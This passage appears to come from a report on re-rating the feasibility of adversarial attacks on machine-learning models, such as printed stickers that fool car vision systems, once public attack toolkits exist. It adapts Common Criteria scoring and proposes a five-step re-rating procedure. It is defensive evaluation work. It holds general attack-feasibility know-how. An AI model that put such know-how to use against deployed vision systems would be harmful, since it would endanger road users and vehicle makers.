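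A public toolkit may reduce the expertise, time and equipment an attacker needs, so lowering all three ratings isn't necessarily double counting. An analyst can avoid most double counting by rating all three factors for one attacker at a time.

Toolkits also differ from the scripts that the committees had in mind, which repeat an attack on another instance of the same product. A toolkit computes a new attack for each model, including models that nobody has studied. One release can therefore affect many products, whereas a script for a particular chip affects only that chip and closely related ones.

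The follower rule can cover this if analysts interpret it broadly. For models, the publication that reopens a rating might be a library release that adds support for a type of detector. The Common Criteria exception for free tools also isn't limited to tools for one product. Both rules can therefore apply to toolkits, but analysts have to know to watch software releases as well as reports about the product.

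Packaging might also affect which attacks an evaluator considers. At the two lowest levels of vulnerability analysis, Common Criteria expects evaluators to know the kind of information found on security mailing lists, but not particular conference papers. At the three higher levels, they have to search research papers too. In a basic evaluation, they could therefore miss an attack described only in a paper, but would be more likely to find one included in a popular free library.

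The lack of a success rate is the hardest gap to close. Analysts can sometimes convert failures into time. If each attempt takes a day and has an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker needs 20 days on average, which scores 4 points. But this doesn't work for the cars in Wang and colleagues' tests, where an attack that failed once failed every time. To address a related gap, ud din and Ahmed add a factor for evading detection to the standard's risk formula, and their stealthy attack then ranks above the cruder ones. An analyst could likewise record the success rate separately, provided it came from tests on the actual product.

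### A procedure for re-rating

The following procedure is an inference from the evidence, not an established method.

1. **Rate the follower.** Choose a plausible attacker who has the public code, and state what access that person has to the model. Use the same approach for the "before" case, with the easiest attacker who could have managed without the toolkit.
2. **Credit only the tasks the code performs.** A library that computes a sticker doesn't obtain a car, print the sticker or test it on the road. Leave the points for those tasks unchanged.
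3. **Count the software once.** Score a handwritten program either as equipment or as the time and expertise needed to write it. When the program becomes public, remove only the points that were there.
4. **Run the attack.** Use the production version of the model, with its real camera if the attack is physical. Try more than one library and several substitute models, and record the working time and the success rate. If the packaged attacks fail, try an adaptive attack, with a current AI agent as well as an expert where possible. Rate the easiest attack that works, and treat an untested defence as no defence.
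5. **Date the rating.** Record the versions of the model, the library and any agent, and keep the points beside the feasibility rating so that a fall from 11 to 4 remains visible. Repeat the test when the model changes, its parameters become public, a library adds a relevant attack or a stronger agent appears.
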